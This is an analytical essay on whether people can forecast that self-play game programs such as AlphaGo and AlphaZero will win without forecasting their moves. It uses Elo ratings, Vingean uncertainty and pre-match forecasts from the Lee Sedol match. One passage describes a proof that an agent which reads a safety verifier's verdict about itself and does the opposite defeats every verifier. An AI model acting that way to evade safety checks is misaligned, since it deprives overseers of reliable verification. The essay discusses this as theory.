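# Predicting that a self-play game agent will win without predicting its moves

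## The question and the programs that test it

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, won a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Anyone who had watched AlphaGo win the first game had a decent reason to expect it to win the second, but no comparable reason to expect its 37th move in that game. Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, as DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026).

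According to an older argument, a weaker player watching a stronger one can normally predict the win but not the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects Garry Kasparov to beat a lesser grandmaster at chess but has no idea what Kasparov will play. Programs like AlphaGo make the argument testable because they leave a full record of their games and because people committed to predictions beforehand.

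Testing whether people can predict that an agent will win without predicting its moves requires two kinds of forecast. An outcome forecast is a probability for the winner, stated before the game. A move forecast is a probability for each possible next move. Where no move forecast succeeded, one can still ask whether experts could explain the moves afterwards.

How well someone can predict a game's moves is little indication of how well they can predict its winner. When two equally strong grandmasters repeat a well-known chess opening, a spectator with a book can predict the next several moves but not the winner. When a beginner plays AlphaGo, the spectator can predict that AlphaGo will win but not which moves it will play. The winner of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul was harder to predict than it seems now, and before the match Lee expected to win in a landslide.

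### The games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an opponent's stone or connected group by occupying every open point next to it. A group that encloses two separate holes, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players aim to fence off empty points, called territory. Black goes first, and White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate. In Seoul, komi was 7.5 points, and the half point ruled out a tie. A weaker player can start with handicap stones already on the board.

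Besides enclosing territory, stones have influence, which Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe as the effect of existing stones on the areas around them. They add that nobody can measure it exactly. Players number the lines from the edge inwards, and much traditional advice refers to these numbers. Stones on the third line secure territory along the side, and stones on the fourth line face the centre and build influence. Baker and Fan report a saying that stones on the second line bring only defeat. Players also memorise joseki, standard corner sequences that leave both sides with a fair share.

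Chess players count material, by convention one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. This makes it easy to spot a sacrifice, which gives up material for a gain that is harder to count. Many games between strong players end in draws.

Chess and Go hide nothing from either player, and in principle one could work out either game completely. In practice, there are too many possible sequences of moves for a spectator or a program to foresee the play by checking them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 turns per game for chess, and about 250 moves and 150 turns for Go. These figures imply roughly 10^124 possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go.

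StarCraft II and Dota 2 are real-time video games in which players see only the parts of the map near their own forces. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds bases and raises an army to destroy the other's buildings. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete to destroy the enemy's central building, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Quick and accurate control matters a lot in both games, so a forecast that the machine will win can come true even if the machine doesn't have a better plan.

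### How the programs choose a move

Game programs have had two parts since the 1950s. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes them as a search function, which simulates the look-ahead that players do in their heads, and an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, worked this way, as did the open-source chess program Stockfish, whose 2016 version scored positions by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

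AlphaGo kept the search but replaced the hand-written judgement with neural networks, which are large formulas whose settings a computer adjusts on examples to make the outputs more accurate. Its two main networks were a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks in stages. A policy network first learned to imitate human players from 30 million positions on an online Go server. On positions held back from training, it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A random guess among 250 legal moves would be right 0.4% of the time, so individual expert moves are fairly predictable. If AlphaGo's play was unpredictable, presumably only a minority of its moves were surprising.

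DeepMind then trained the network through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The current network played a randomly chosen earlier version, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. The resulting network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of their games. Finally, DeepMind trained the value network on another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. An attempt to train it on complete human games had failed because successive positions differ by one stone but share a result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

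During a game the networks guide a tree search, a look-ahead through possible continuations. AlphaGo simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step it follows the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus. Q is the average evaluation of the lines that have gone through that move so far. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits the move has already had. At the end of each line, the program evaluates the position by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of a fast game played from there to the finish. When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

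Because of that bonus, a program trained on human games can play a move that hardly any human would. A move with P = 0.3 and 299 visits has the same bonus as a move with P = 0.001 and no visits: 0.001 times the same factor. As visits to the obvious move accumulate, the search tries the unlikely one, and if the lines through it score well, its Q value brings the search back to it. P came from the network trained to imitate people, which worked better in that role than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people pick out a more varied set of promising moves.

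AlphaGo's evaluation also does not count the margin of victory. The program will take a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty points. Someone who judges moves by the points they gain can easily mistake this choice for an error.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, dropped the human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a loop that starts from random play. The network and the search together play games against themselves, the network learns from those games to predict the moves and the eventual winner, and the improved network goes back into the search for the next round. AlphaZero carried the method over to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. It has a single network, which takes a position and returns move probabilities **p** and an expected result v. Its training, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues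 (2017) set out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, minimises the quantity

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1), **π** is the set of move probabilities that the search arrived at, and the last term keeps the network's settings θ small. The first term penalises a bad outcome forecast and the second a bad move forecast. So AlphaZero contains both kinds of forecast, and both concern its own play: v estimates the result, and **p** estimates where its own search will settle. The search can overturn **p**, which means that not even the program's own network reliably gives the move in advance.

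DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, and OpenAI's Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, play without tree search, using a network that turns what it can observe of the game directly into the next action. AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human games, while OpenAI Five started from scratch. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team also built a one-against-one player, and that it tested the five-hero system against the professional team OG and in a larger event called OpenAI Arena. The lack of search limits how the programs' moves can be explained. An expert can go through the continuation that AlphaGo rated most likely, which is in its search tree, and argue with it, but AlphaStar and OpenAI Five produce no such line.

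DeepMind never released AlphaGo or AlphaZero for others to run, but two open projects, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo, followed their methods. Volunteers train Leela Chess Zero on donated computing power, and David Wu created KataGo, which plays Go. Anyone can download either program and run it on as many positions as they like, so both are well suited to independent testing.

| Program | Year | Game | Training began from human games? | Tree search at play time? |
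|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (versions that met Fan Hui and Lee Sedol) | 2015–16 | Go | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | Go | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Chess, shogi, Go | No | Yes |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2018 | Chess | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Five | 2018–19 | Dota 2 | No | No |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft II | Yes | No |
| KataGo | 2019 | Go | No | Yes |

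### What a rating forecasts

The standard tool for outcome forecasts is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.1), about 0.91. An 800-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.01), about 0.99. Nothing in the formula refers to a move, a position or the rules of any game. It forecasts a result from past results and is silent on the means.

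Small rating leads between successive versions add up to large ones. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new version took over the self-play games only if it won 55% of its games against the best version so far. By the formula, that is a lead of about 35 points, which is hardly noticeable in a single game. On DeepMind's chart of the finished versions, the one that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 is rated at roughly 3,100, the Seoul version at 3,700, Master at 4,800 and AlphaGo Zero above 5,000. By these ratings, the Seoul version would have scored about 97% against the program of five months earlier. Outsiders could not have worked that out before the match, because the only games they had to go on were the October version's, against a professional ranked far below Lee.

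Ratings have other limits as forecasts. An expected score of 0.75 can mean three wins in four games, or two wins and two draws. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, but it drew so many that it scored 64%, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 100 points. A rating holds only within the pool of players whose results went into it. Forecasting from a single number per player also works only if strength carries over from one opponent to the next, and it doesn't if somebody finds an error that one particular program keeps making.

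### Three grades of explanation

No comparable formula exists for how well somebody has explained a move, but some explanations commit their authors to more than others. The least demanding kind gives a move a purpose after the result is known. Hassabis offers one for move 37 when he writes that a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. That may be true, but a won game of Go contains many stones that turned out useful, and the remark leaves open what would have happened if this one had been played elsewhere. If AlphaGo had lost, the commentators' first verdict on the move could have been used to explain the loss.

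A better explanation includes variations, which are sequences of moves and replies that a strong player who disagrees can play through and try to refute. Baker and Fan give such an explanation for AlphaGo's early invasion at the 3-3 point, the intersection on the third line from both edges of a corner. The invasion takes the corner at once, but players had long thought it wrong for the opening because the textbook continuation gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out several of the textbook exchanges. Baker and Fan compare the two sequences and argue that AlphaGo's shorter one gives the opponent only moderate influence, while the invader can still escape along the side or finish the sequence later.

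Baker and Fan's account of another game is weaker. AlphaGo had placed six stones along the second line, and they explain that this kept White's stones apart and let AlphaGo wear down White's influence from the top and bottom. They don't compare this with any alternative sequence of moves, and their explanation would be hard to disprove because nobody can measure influence exactly. Both were also members of the AlphaGo team, so they had some interest in the moves turning out to be deep.

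The program's search can supply variations to check against the moves played. In an informal game that Silver and colleagues describe, AlphaGo's main line included one reply by Fan Hui, but he played another. In his commentary after the game, Fan said he preferred the reply in AlphaGo's line.

The most demanding grade is the transferable explanation, which lets a person find or predict similar moves in new positions. An obvious test is to teach the explanation to some players and not to others, and count how often each group finds the program's move in positions that neither has seen. Imitation by professionals is weaker evidence, since a player can memorise a corner sequence without understanding it. Baker and Fan mention that Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, won a tournament game after trying AlphaGo's new version of a complicated joseki called the Magic Sword, though Kim presumably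 won many other games without it.

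## The argument that results can be foreseen when actions cannot

The argument goes back to a story that the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge found he could not write. In the 1960s Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. He had in mind a sequel about the first amplified human but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page in an online reference work on AI, opens with Vinge's account of the letter. To work out what a far cleverer character would do, an author would already have to be that clever.

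Vinge (1993) drew a bleak conclusion from this in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describing writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations ended in something unknowable. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes two people who thought Vinge had gone too far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, whatever else it did, and Michael Nielsen thought people could at least use the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

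In his October 2008 version of the argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker mind can't foresee a stronger one's actions but denies that it is equally ignorant of the results. In his chess example on Read the Sequences, he is too weak a player to tell Garry Kasparov from "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster, by their moves. He would guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better must therefore be about the final position. He puts more probability on positions that count as wins for Kasparov than on draws or wins for Mr. G. Kasparov's winning positions are a huge and vague class, but the result of the game can still prove Yudkowsky wrong.

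He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is sure that they will arrive, and he would be just as sure if they had started from another part of town. Astronomers forecast the planets by working forward step by step from known positions, whereas the passenger can predict the arrival without knowing the turns or the starting point.

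Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, appeared on 24 October 2008. According to a reading-group post, *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, the essay holds that the unpredictability of intelligence differs from noise because the outcomes are predictable even though the actions are not. Arbital later used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the way observers become less confident of a program's exact actions, and more confident of the final outcome, as the program gets smarter.

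The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restates the argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* with the chess program Stockfish 17 as its example. Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict the program's moves in a match against them, but they could easily predict that it would win.

### Three claims and what each needs

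People who make this argument usually assert three things together:

- (a) The result is predictable.
- (b) A weaker observer cannot predict the moves.
- (c) A surprising move should raise the observer's estimate that the player will win.

Any of these can be true while another is false, and they need different conditions.

For claim (a), the observer has to know what the player is trying to do. Yudkowsky, as the passenger, must know that his friend wants him to make his flight, is a competent planner and knows the city. A chess player's goal is normally obvious, but if Kasparov had agreed to throw a game, an observer who didn't know this would forecast the wrong result. Outside games, the goal is harder to identify. Arbital argues that observers could still recognise intelligence without knowing the goal, since anyone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that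 it moved electrical power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. But judging that the builders were competent isn't enough to predict who will win or what outcome the builders will bring about.

*If Anyone Builds It* extends the argument from chess to AI systems that act in the real world, where smarter systems would more reliably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". The chess example does not help identify that destination. Reviewers doubt the book's wider case. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats it as unproven, and Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* rejects it in its title. A reader can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about Stockfish and still agree with the reviewers.

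Claim (a) also requires knowing the players' relative strength. Unlike the friend going to the airport, Kasparov has an opponent who is trying to stop him, so it isn't enough to know that he is good. The observer has to know that he is better than this opponent by enough that luck and off days won't change the result. That knowledge comes mostly from past results. One could object that claim (a) is then ordinary extrapolation, since the Elo formula also forecasts a winner from past results, without using any information about what the players want.

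I think the best answer to this is to imagine the friend driving to the airport from a different house. A record of successful trips from one house is little evidence about trips from another unless we assume that the driver picks each turn in order to reach the airport. Knowing the goal lets the observer extend the forecast to situations that the record doesn't cover. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends a forecast in this way to a match that has never been held. It offers to bet its author's life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters, conferring over one move a day.

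Some of the claims need a more demanding sense of "stronger" than others. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess parable, a player called Mr. Humman insists that no top player is strictly better than another, because each is weaker in some places and stronger in others. But a player can be worse in some positions and still win nearly every match, so results can still be forecast and his point does not refute claim (a). It is a more serious objection to claims (b) and (c), which concern particular moves, because a player who is stronger overall may be weaker in the position on the board.

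Claims (b) and (c) also require a game in which it is possible to play better than the observer. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives tic-tac-toe as a game where this isn't possible. People who know the basic strategy already play perfectly, so even the cleverest opponent has no brilliant move to find and can only draw with them. The draw is still predictable, but not because of the opponent's superior intelligence.

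### Why the move forecasts leave out the result

An observer can know more about a game's result than about its moves, though this may seem impossible because the moves determine the result. Arbital illustrates the puzzle with Deep Blue and an imaginary player called RandomBlue.

Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer gives every legal move a probability. Even a beginner can do this and be well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% chance occur about 5% of the time, by giving each move 5% when there are 20 legal moves. RandomBlue is a player that draws its moves at random from the observer's probabilities. In any given position, the observer has the same move forecast for both players, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

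A small invented example shows the size of the difference. Suppose a game has ten critical moments. At each there are three plausible moves, of which only one holds the position, and the other two lose. The observer can't tell which one holds and gives each a probability of one third. A master finds the right move every time. An imitator draws at random from the observer's forecast, and so survives a single moment with probability 1/3 and all ten with probability

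(1/3)^10 = 1/59,049.

The master is certain to survive all ten critical moments. Even a master who goes wrong at one in a hundred survives all ten with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%.

The two players differ in how their choices relate to which move holds. Call the three moves A, B and C. The master chooses A exactly when A holds, so the probability that A holds and the master chooses it is 1/3. The imitator's draw is independent of which move holds, so the same probability for the imitator is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Summing over the three moves gives the chance of surviving the moment, which is 1 for the master and 1/3 for the imitator. A move forecast gives only the probability that the player chooses each move, which is 1/3 for both players. The observer's confidence in the master is a belief about how the master's choice relates to which move holds, and a move forecast does not include that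 relation.

An observer with unlimited computing power would not have this problem. The rules of chess determine which move holds, so this observer would work out the move, give it probability 1 for the master, and predict the result from the move forecasts. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that an ordinary observer cannot do this because the rules fix a vast structure of possible games, and no person or program, including Stockfish, can examine all of it.

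Standard theories of rational choice poorly describe an agent that can foresee a result but not the actions leading to it, because they assume logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of what one already knows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that, under this assumption, an agent that trusts its future self to act rationally must also be able to predict exactly what that self will do. A discussion of *Vingean Agency* on LessWrong compares the difficulty to understanding why a balloon swells when the air inside warms. Temperature is a useful idea for people who can't follow every molecule, but it seems to disappear from a description of every molecule.

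How much the move forecasts leave out depends on how good the observer is. In the ten-moment game, a stronger observer would put more than a third on the right move, and an imitator who drew from that observer's forecasts would do better:

| Observer's probability for the move that holds | Chance that the imitator survives all ten moments |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |
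| 1 | 100% |

RandomBlue would be a dangerous opponent if Kasparov supplied the forecasts. But even with a very good forecaster, who puts 90% on every critical move, RandomBlue still loses about two games in three. Small doubts about individual moves compound over a game, so an observer can forecast a program's moves well and still know much more about the result than those forecasts contain.

### When a surprising move is good news for the player

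Claim (c) is the boldest of the three. According to Arbital, when Deep Blue plays a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should expect to do worse than before, but if RandomBlue plays the same move in the same position, the observer should expect to win sooner.

Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so if it plays a strange move instead of the obvious one, it must have rated the strange move higher. The obvious move might have been worse than the observer thought, but that alone would not explain the choice, because the strange move had to beat every other move too. The strange move is therefore probably much better than it looked. RandomBlue draws its moves at random without comparing them, so when it plays a move that the observer rated as poor, the move probably is poor.

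Some invented numbers make the logic easier to check, and also show where it breaks. Suppose the obvious move gives the player a 60% chance of winning. The strange move looks bad, and the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that it is bad, leaving the player with a 20% chance of winning. But there is a 10% chance that it is brilliant and wins 90% of the time. A player who never misjudges a position will choose the strange move only when it is brilliant. Before the move, the observer puts the player's chance of winning at

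0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63%.

The observer's estimate rises to 90% if the agent plays the strange move. It falls slightly, to 60%, if the agent plays the obvious one, because the observer then knows there was no brilliant move to find.

Suppose the player sometimes makes mistakes, and chooses the strange move one time in ten when it is bad. The move then appears because it is brilliant in 10% of such positions and by mistake in another 9%. An observer who sees it should lower the player's estimated chance of winning from 59% to about 57%. With the other numbers unchanged, the estimate would stay the same if the player made this mistake one time in twelve.

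Claim (c) therefore requires that, among the moves that surprise the observer, the brilliant ones outnumber the blunders by a wide enough margin. A player can be stronger than the observer and usually find the best move, yet fail this test in a particular kind of position. One example, from a discussion under *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, another LessWrong post, is the fortress, a chess position where the weaker side has built a defence that nobody can break through. Stockfish can misjudge fortresses that people understand. According to one participant, detecting them hasn't been worth the added complexity, and a version of Stockfish that handled them would probably be slightly weaker overall. Someone who knew this would be right to distrust a surprising Stockfish move in a fortress and still bet on Stockfish to win the match. AlphaGo also made blunders in its fourth game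 against Lee Sedol that its general strength would not have led anyone to expect.

Claim (c) also depends on the observer having sensible expectations. A beginner who finds every grandmaster move surprising learns nothing from one more surprise.

### If you could predict its moves, would you be as strong?

The usual support for claim (b) is a short argument, which Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies to Deep Blue. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play the same moves and be at least as good as it is. You aren't that good, so you don't always know exactly where it would move.

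This argument is valid, but it rules out only perfect prediction. Suppose the ten critical moments described earlier occur in a game where the master makes 40 moves. The observer predicts all 30 routine moves, guesses at the critical ones, and gets a third of those guesses right. On average, the observer then predicts about 33 of the 40 moves, or 83%. An observer who played these guesses against a strong opponent would almost certainly lose, and would be a far weaker player than the master despite predicting most of the master's moves. The argument allows a score of 83%, or even 97%, as long as the missed moves are ones that matter. How often people can predict the moves of AlphaGo or AlphaZero therefore has to be measured.

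Observers who can't predict an agent's next move can often rule out many moves. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach, giving mathematical bounds on an agent's possible behaviour rather than a single forecast. As a crude example from chess, a spectator can predict that a grandmaster in a level position won't give away a queen for nothing. If that is right, the spectator has predicted something about the next move, though perhaps nothing very useful.

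The argument also applies only to people working without a machine, as Arbital acknowledges. With KataGo or Leela Chess Zero, an observer can set up the position, run the program with the same settings, and usually see its next move. A reader commenting on the Arbital page asks whether a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. In theory they could, although it would take an impractically long time. That person would play as well as Deep Blue, so the principle still holds, but only because they would be using Deep Blue's calculations to choose their moves.

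*Relative Abstracted Agency* places these methods at the ends of a range. At one end, an observer reasons from a player's goal and largely ignores how the player will reach it, like an amateur forecasting the result of a game against Stockfish. At the other end, the observer simulates the player step by step. Rerunning a program, the extreme case of simulation, gives the program's next move but doesn't forecast the whole game unless the observer can also simulate the opponent.

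Yampolskiy turns the argument about Deep Blue into what he presents as a proof about superintelligence. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its goals, even if we know them. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can make such predictions.

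The proof has the same gap as the chess version. For the proof to work, "accurately" has to mean "without exception", because someone who predicts 83% of the decisions can't reproduce all of them. Yampolskiy concedes that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and later concludes that a lower intelligence can't predict *all* the decisions of a higher one, which is a much weaker result than his title suggests. The step from making the same decisions to being as smart is also doubtful. A tournament cheat who relays KataGo's moves from a hidden phone makes the same decisions as KataGo without being as good at Go.

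Yampolskiy's examples are Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and AlphaZero. He writes that their developers could predict only that each program would try to win, "and win it did". The developers could predict the attempt because they knew the program's goal, but to predict a win they needed evidence of its strength relative to its opponents. Deep Blue was also trying to win in 1996, when it lost a match to Kasparov.

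He also offers a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the agent. This can't be right in general. A beginner who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance will be equally surprised by every move, whether the player is a club champion or Stockfish. Yudkowsky also notes that an agent less competent than a person can be unpredictable if it searches among options that people have trouble thinking about. Surprise is therefore poor evidence of a gap in ability, and it doesn't show whether the agent or the observer is more capable.

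Another impossibility result needs no assumption about who is smarter. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that for every algorithm that takes a description of an agent and always returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, there is some agent about which it is always wrong. This agent has access to its own description and runs the algorithm on itself. If the verdict is "safe", the agent makes an unsafe request, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it makes only safe ones. The agent can be very simple, since it only has to do the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

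Unlike Yampolskiy's loose proof, this one is sound, but it bears on a different claim. The verdict concerns the kind of thing the agent will do, not each step, so the proof is closer to a limit on claim (a). It also shows only that every predictor fails on some agent. AlphaGo doesn't read forecasts of its results and then act to falsify them, so there is no reason to think those forecasts fail in this way.

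### Coins, thermostats and random players

Many processes have unpredictable steps but a predictable overall result, and most of them aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, but 100 tosses will produce between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computational systems whose large-scale behaviour can be predicted without running them, even though their details can't. Since coin tosses also combine unpredictable steps with a predictable result, Yudkowsky's observation about Kasparov may not seem remarkable.

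Coins are different because the forecast of the total can be calculated from the forecasts of the individual tosses. If each toss has a 50% chance of heads and the tosses are independent, the 96% follows. The same method applied to the ten critical moments gives 1 in 59,049, which is badly wrong for the master. The coin forecast is also safe because 96% of all possible sequences of 100 tosses have between 40 and 60 heads, whereas most ways of moving pieces against a strong grandmaster don't end in a win.

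Readers' comments on *Belief in Intelligence* at GreaterWrong, which also carries the essay, include two better versions of the objection. One is that a pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, but everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader replies that a pinball machine is like the coin, because once you have a probability for each bounce, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom without considering where anything is trying to go. Probabilities for Kasparov's individual moves wouldn't be enough to show that he wins unless you also knew that he was trying to.

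The other comment, about thermostats, is harder to dismiss. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter argues that this isn't strange, because any system that adjusts its actions to reach a goal will have predictable results and unpredictable actions, and that Kasparov differs only in that we don't know how the adjusting works.

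This seems right about claim (a), and it makes the claim less mysterious. But the thermostat's actions are unpredictable for a different reason than a chess player's moves. An observer who knew the room temperature at each moment could say exactly when the heating would switch on. Yudkowsky's airport drive falls between the two cases. The passenger can't predict his friend's turns because he doesn't know the streets, and with a map he probably could, without becoming any cleverer. A chess spectator already sees the whole board and knows the rules, but can't work out which move is best. So the airport drive is a good illustration of claim (a) but a poor one of claim (b), which is about being outthought.

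A player who moves completely at random is the most awkward case for this argument. Its moves are surprising, but an observer can predict that it will lose, and each absurd move makes the observer more confident. The statement "I can't predict its moves, but I know how this will end" could therefore describe either Kasparov or a random number generator.

Arbital's contrast between Deep Blue and RandomBlue answers this by assuming that the observer knows which of the two is playing. Without that knowledge, a strange move can suggest that the player is choosing at random. Suppose a spectator at a Go game thinks an unknown player is equally likely to be a master or to be choosing at random among 250 legal moves. The player makes a move that the spectator would expect from a master one time in a thousand. A random player would make it one time in 250, or four times as often, so the spectator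 should now think the odds are four to one that the player is choosing at random. The move lowers the spectator's estimate of this player, even though it would raise the estimate of a player of proven strength. The spectator can't tell from the move alone which case applies, and needs to know how the player's earlier games ended.

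## Forecasts of the winner in even matches

Fan Hui expected to beat AlphaGo when he played it in October 2015, and the referee, Toby Manning of the British Go Association, also expected Fan to win. AlphaGo won all five games. In January 2016, after a match against Lee Sedol was announced for March, *Nature* asked players and researchers who would win. Their answers appear in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Top professionals' expectations appear in a memo that Hyung Gu Lynn, a scholar of Korea, wrote when AlphaGo led the match 2–0, and in an IEEE press release, *Top-Ranked Player Challenges Facebook USA’s DarkForest* (2016).

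| Forecaster | Forecast before the match | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | An overwhelming win for himself | Lynn |
| Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world | Lee wins 5–0 or 4–1 | Lynn |
| Chun-Hsun Chou, a leading Taiwanese professional | Lee wins every game | IEEE |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program solved draughts | Lee wins | Scientific American |
| Hajin Lee, International Go Federation | 50% each | Scientific American |
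| David Silver, DeepMind | "Very disappointed if we lose", but "anything is possible" | Scientific American |

AlphaGo won 4–1. Hajin Lee made the best forecast among the outsiders. If each game had been a coin toss, AlphaGo would have won at least four of the five about 19% of the time, so the result does not rule out her forecast. The four forecasts above hers in the table named the wrong winner.

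The score against Fan was a poor guide to the match against Lee because it indicated a minimum for AlphaGo's strength but no maximum. A player who wins 55% of games against Fan will win five in a row about one time in twenty, and a player who never loses to him will do it every time. Lee would probably also have beaten Fan easily, so the result did little to help predict whether he or AlphaGo would win.

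Professionals could also study the moves in the published games from October, but AlphaGo gained roughly 600 rating points between those games and the match in Seoul. Suppose an expert had judged, correctly, that Lee was 400 points better than the program in October. The Elo formula would then give Lee a 91% chance of winning each game and about a 99% chance of winning the match. With 600 more points, the program becomes a 76% favourite in each game and a 91% favourite in the match. An accurate assessment of the October games would therefore have led to a confident but wrong forecast. The American professional Michael Redmond noticed the change during the second game. In comments published in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), he said the program's opening was now as strong as the middle game and endgame he had admired in earlier games.

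Schaeffer looked beyond the games to the history of computer chess. Chess programs had regularly beaten grandmasters from 1989, but Deep Blue needed another eight years to beat Kasparov, and he thought AlphaGo might reach the top "within a year or two". He was right that it would get there but underestimated how quickly. Other professionals hardly considered the program's strength. Chou recalls that many of them took the match for a Google advertising campaign. Hajin Lee had also assumed at first that the challenger had no idea how strong Lee Sedol was, and she moved to 50% only after hearing more about the program.

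Chou had expected Lee to win all five games, but after one game he saw a possibility that Lee would win none. This large revision was reasonable. Suppose a spectator thinks there is a 10% chance that AlphaGo is the stronger player and wins 80% of the games, and a 90% chance that it is far weaker and wins 5%. An AlphaGo win is sixteen times as likely in the first case, so one win raises the probability that AlphaGo is stronger from 10% to 64%, and a second raises it to 97%.

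Ke Jie revised his forecast less. With AlphaGo leading Lee 2–0, he gave himself a 60–70% chance of beating it. He had some grounds for this, having won eight of his ten games against Lee. By the Elo formula, an 80% score puts him about 240 points above Lee, and a 60–70% chance puts him 70 to 150 points above AlphaGo. AlphaGo would then be 90 to 170 points above Lee and would score between 63% and 73% against him. It scored 80%, about as close to that range as one could expect over five games. Ke never played that version. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, he lost all three games to AlphaGo Master, which DeepMind rated about 1,100 points higher.

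Strong players could not easily tell from the board who was winning. According to Google's account of the Seoul match, the first game was close throughout, and in the fifth the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead. In Wuzhen, Ke thought in the middle of the second game that he was very close to winning (Google, 2017). Someone who couldn't play Go and knew only the results of the previous games would have predicted the winner more confidently than the commentators did, but would have been wrong about the fourth game in Seoul, which Lee won. Ke's half-point loss in his first game doesn't show that AlphaGo nearly lost either, because AlphaGo's evaluation did not take into account the size of a win.

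### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

AlphaStar's matches offer few forecasts to test, because it played the StarCraft II professionals TLO and MaNa in private and DeepMind announced the wins later. OpenAI (2019) notes that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had both beaten good professionals in private and then lost live. Anyone who extrapolated from AlphaStar's private wins would have picked the wrong winner of its live match against MaNa.

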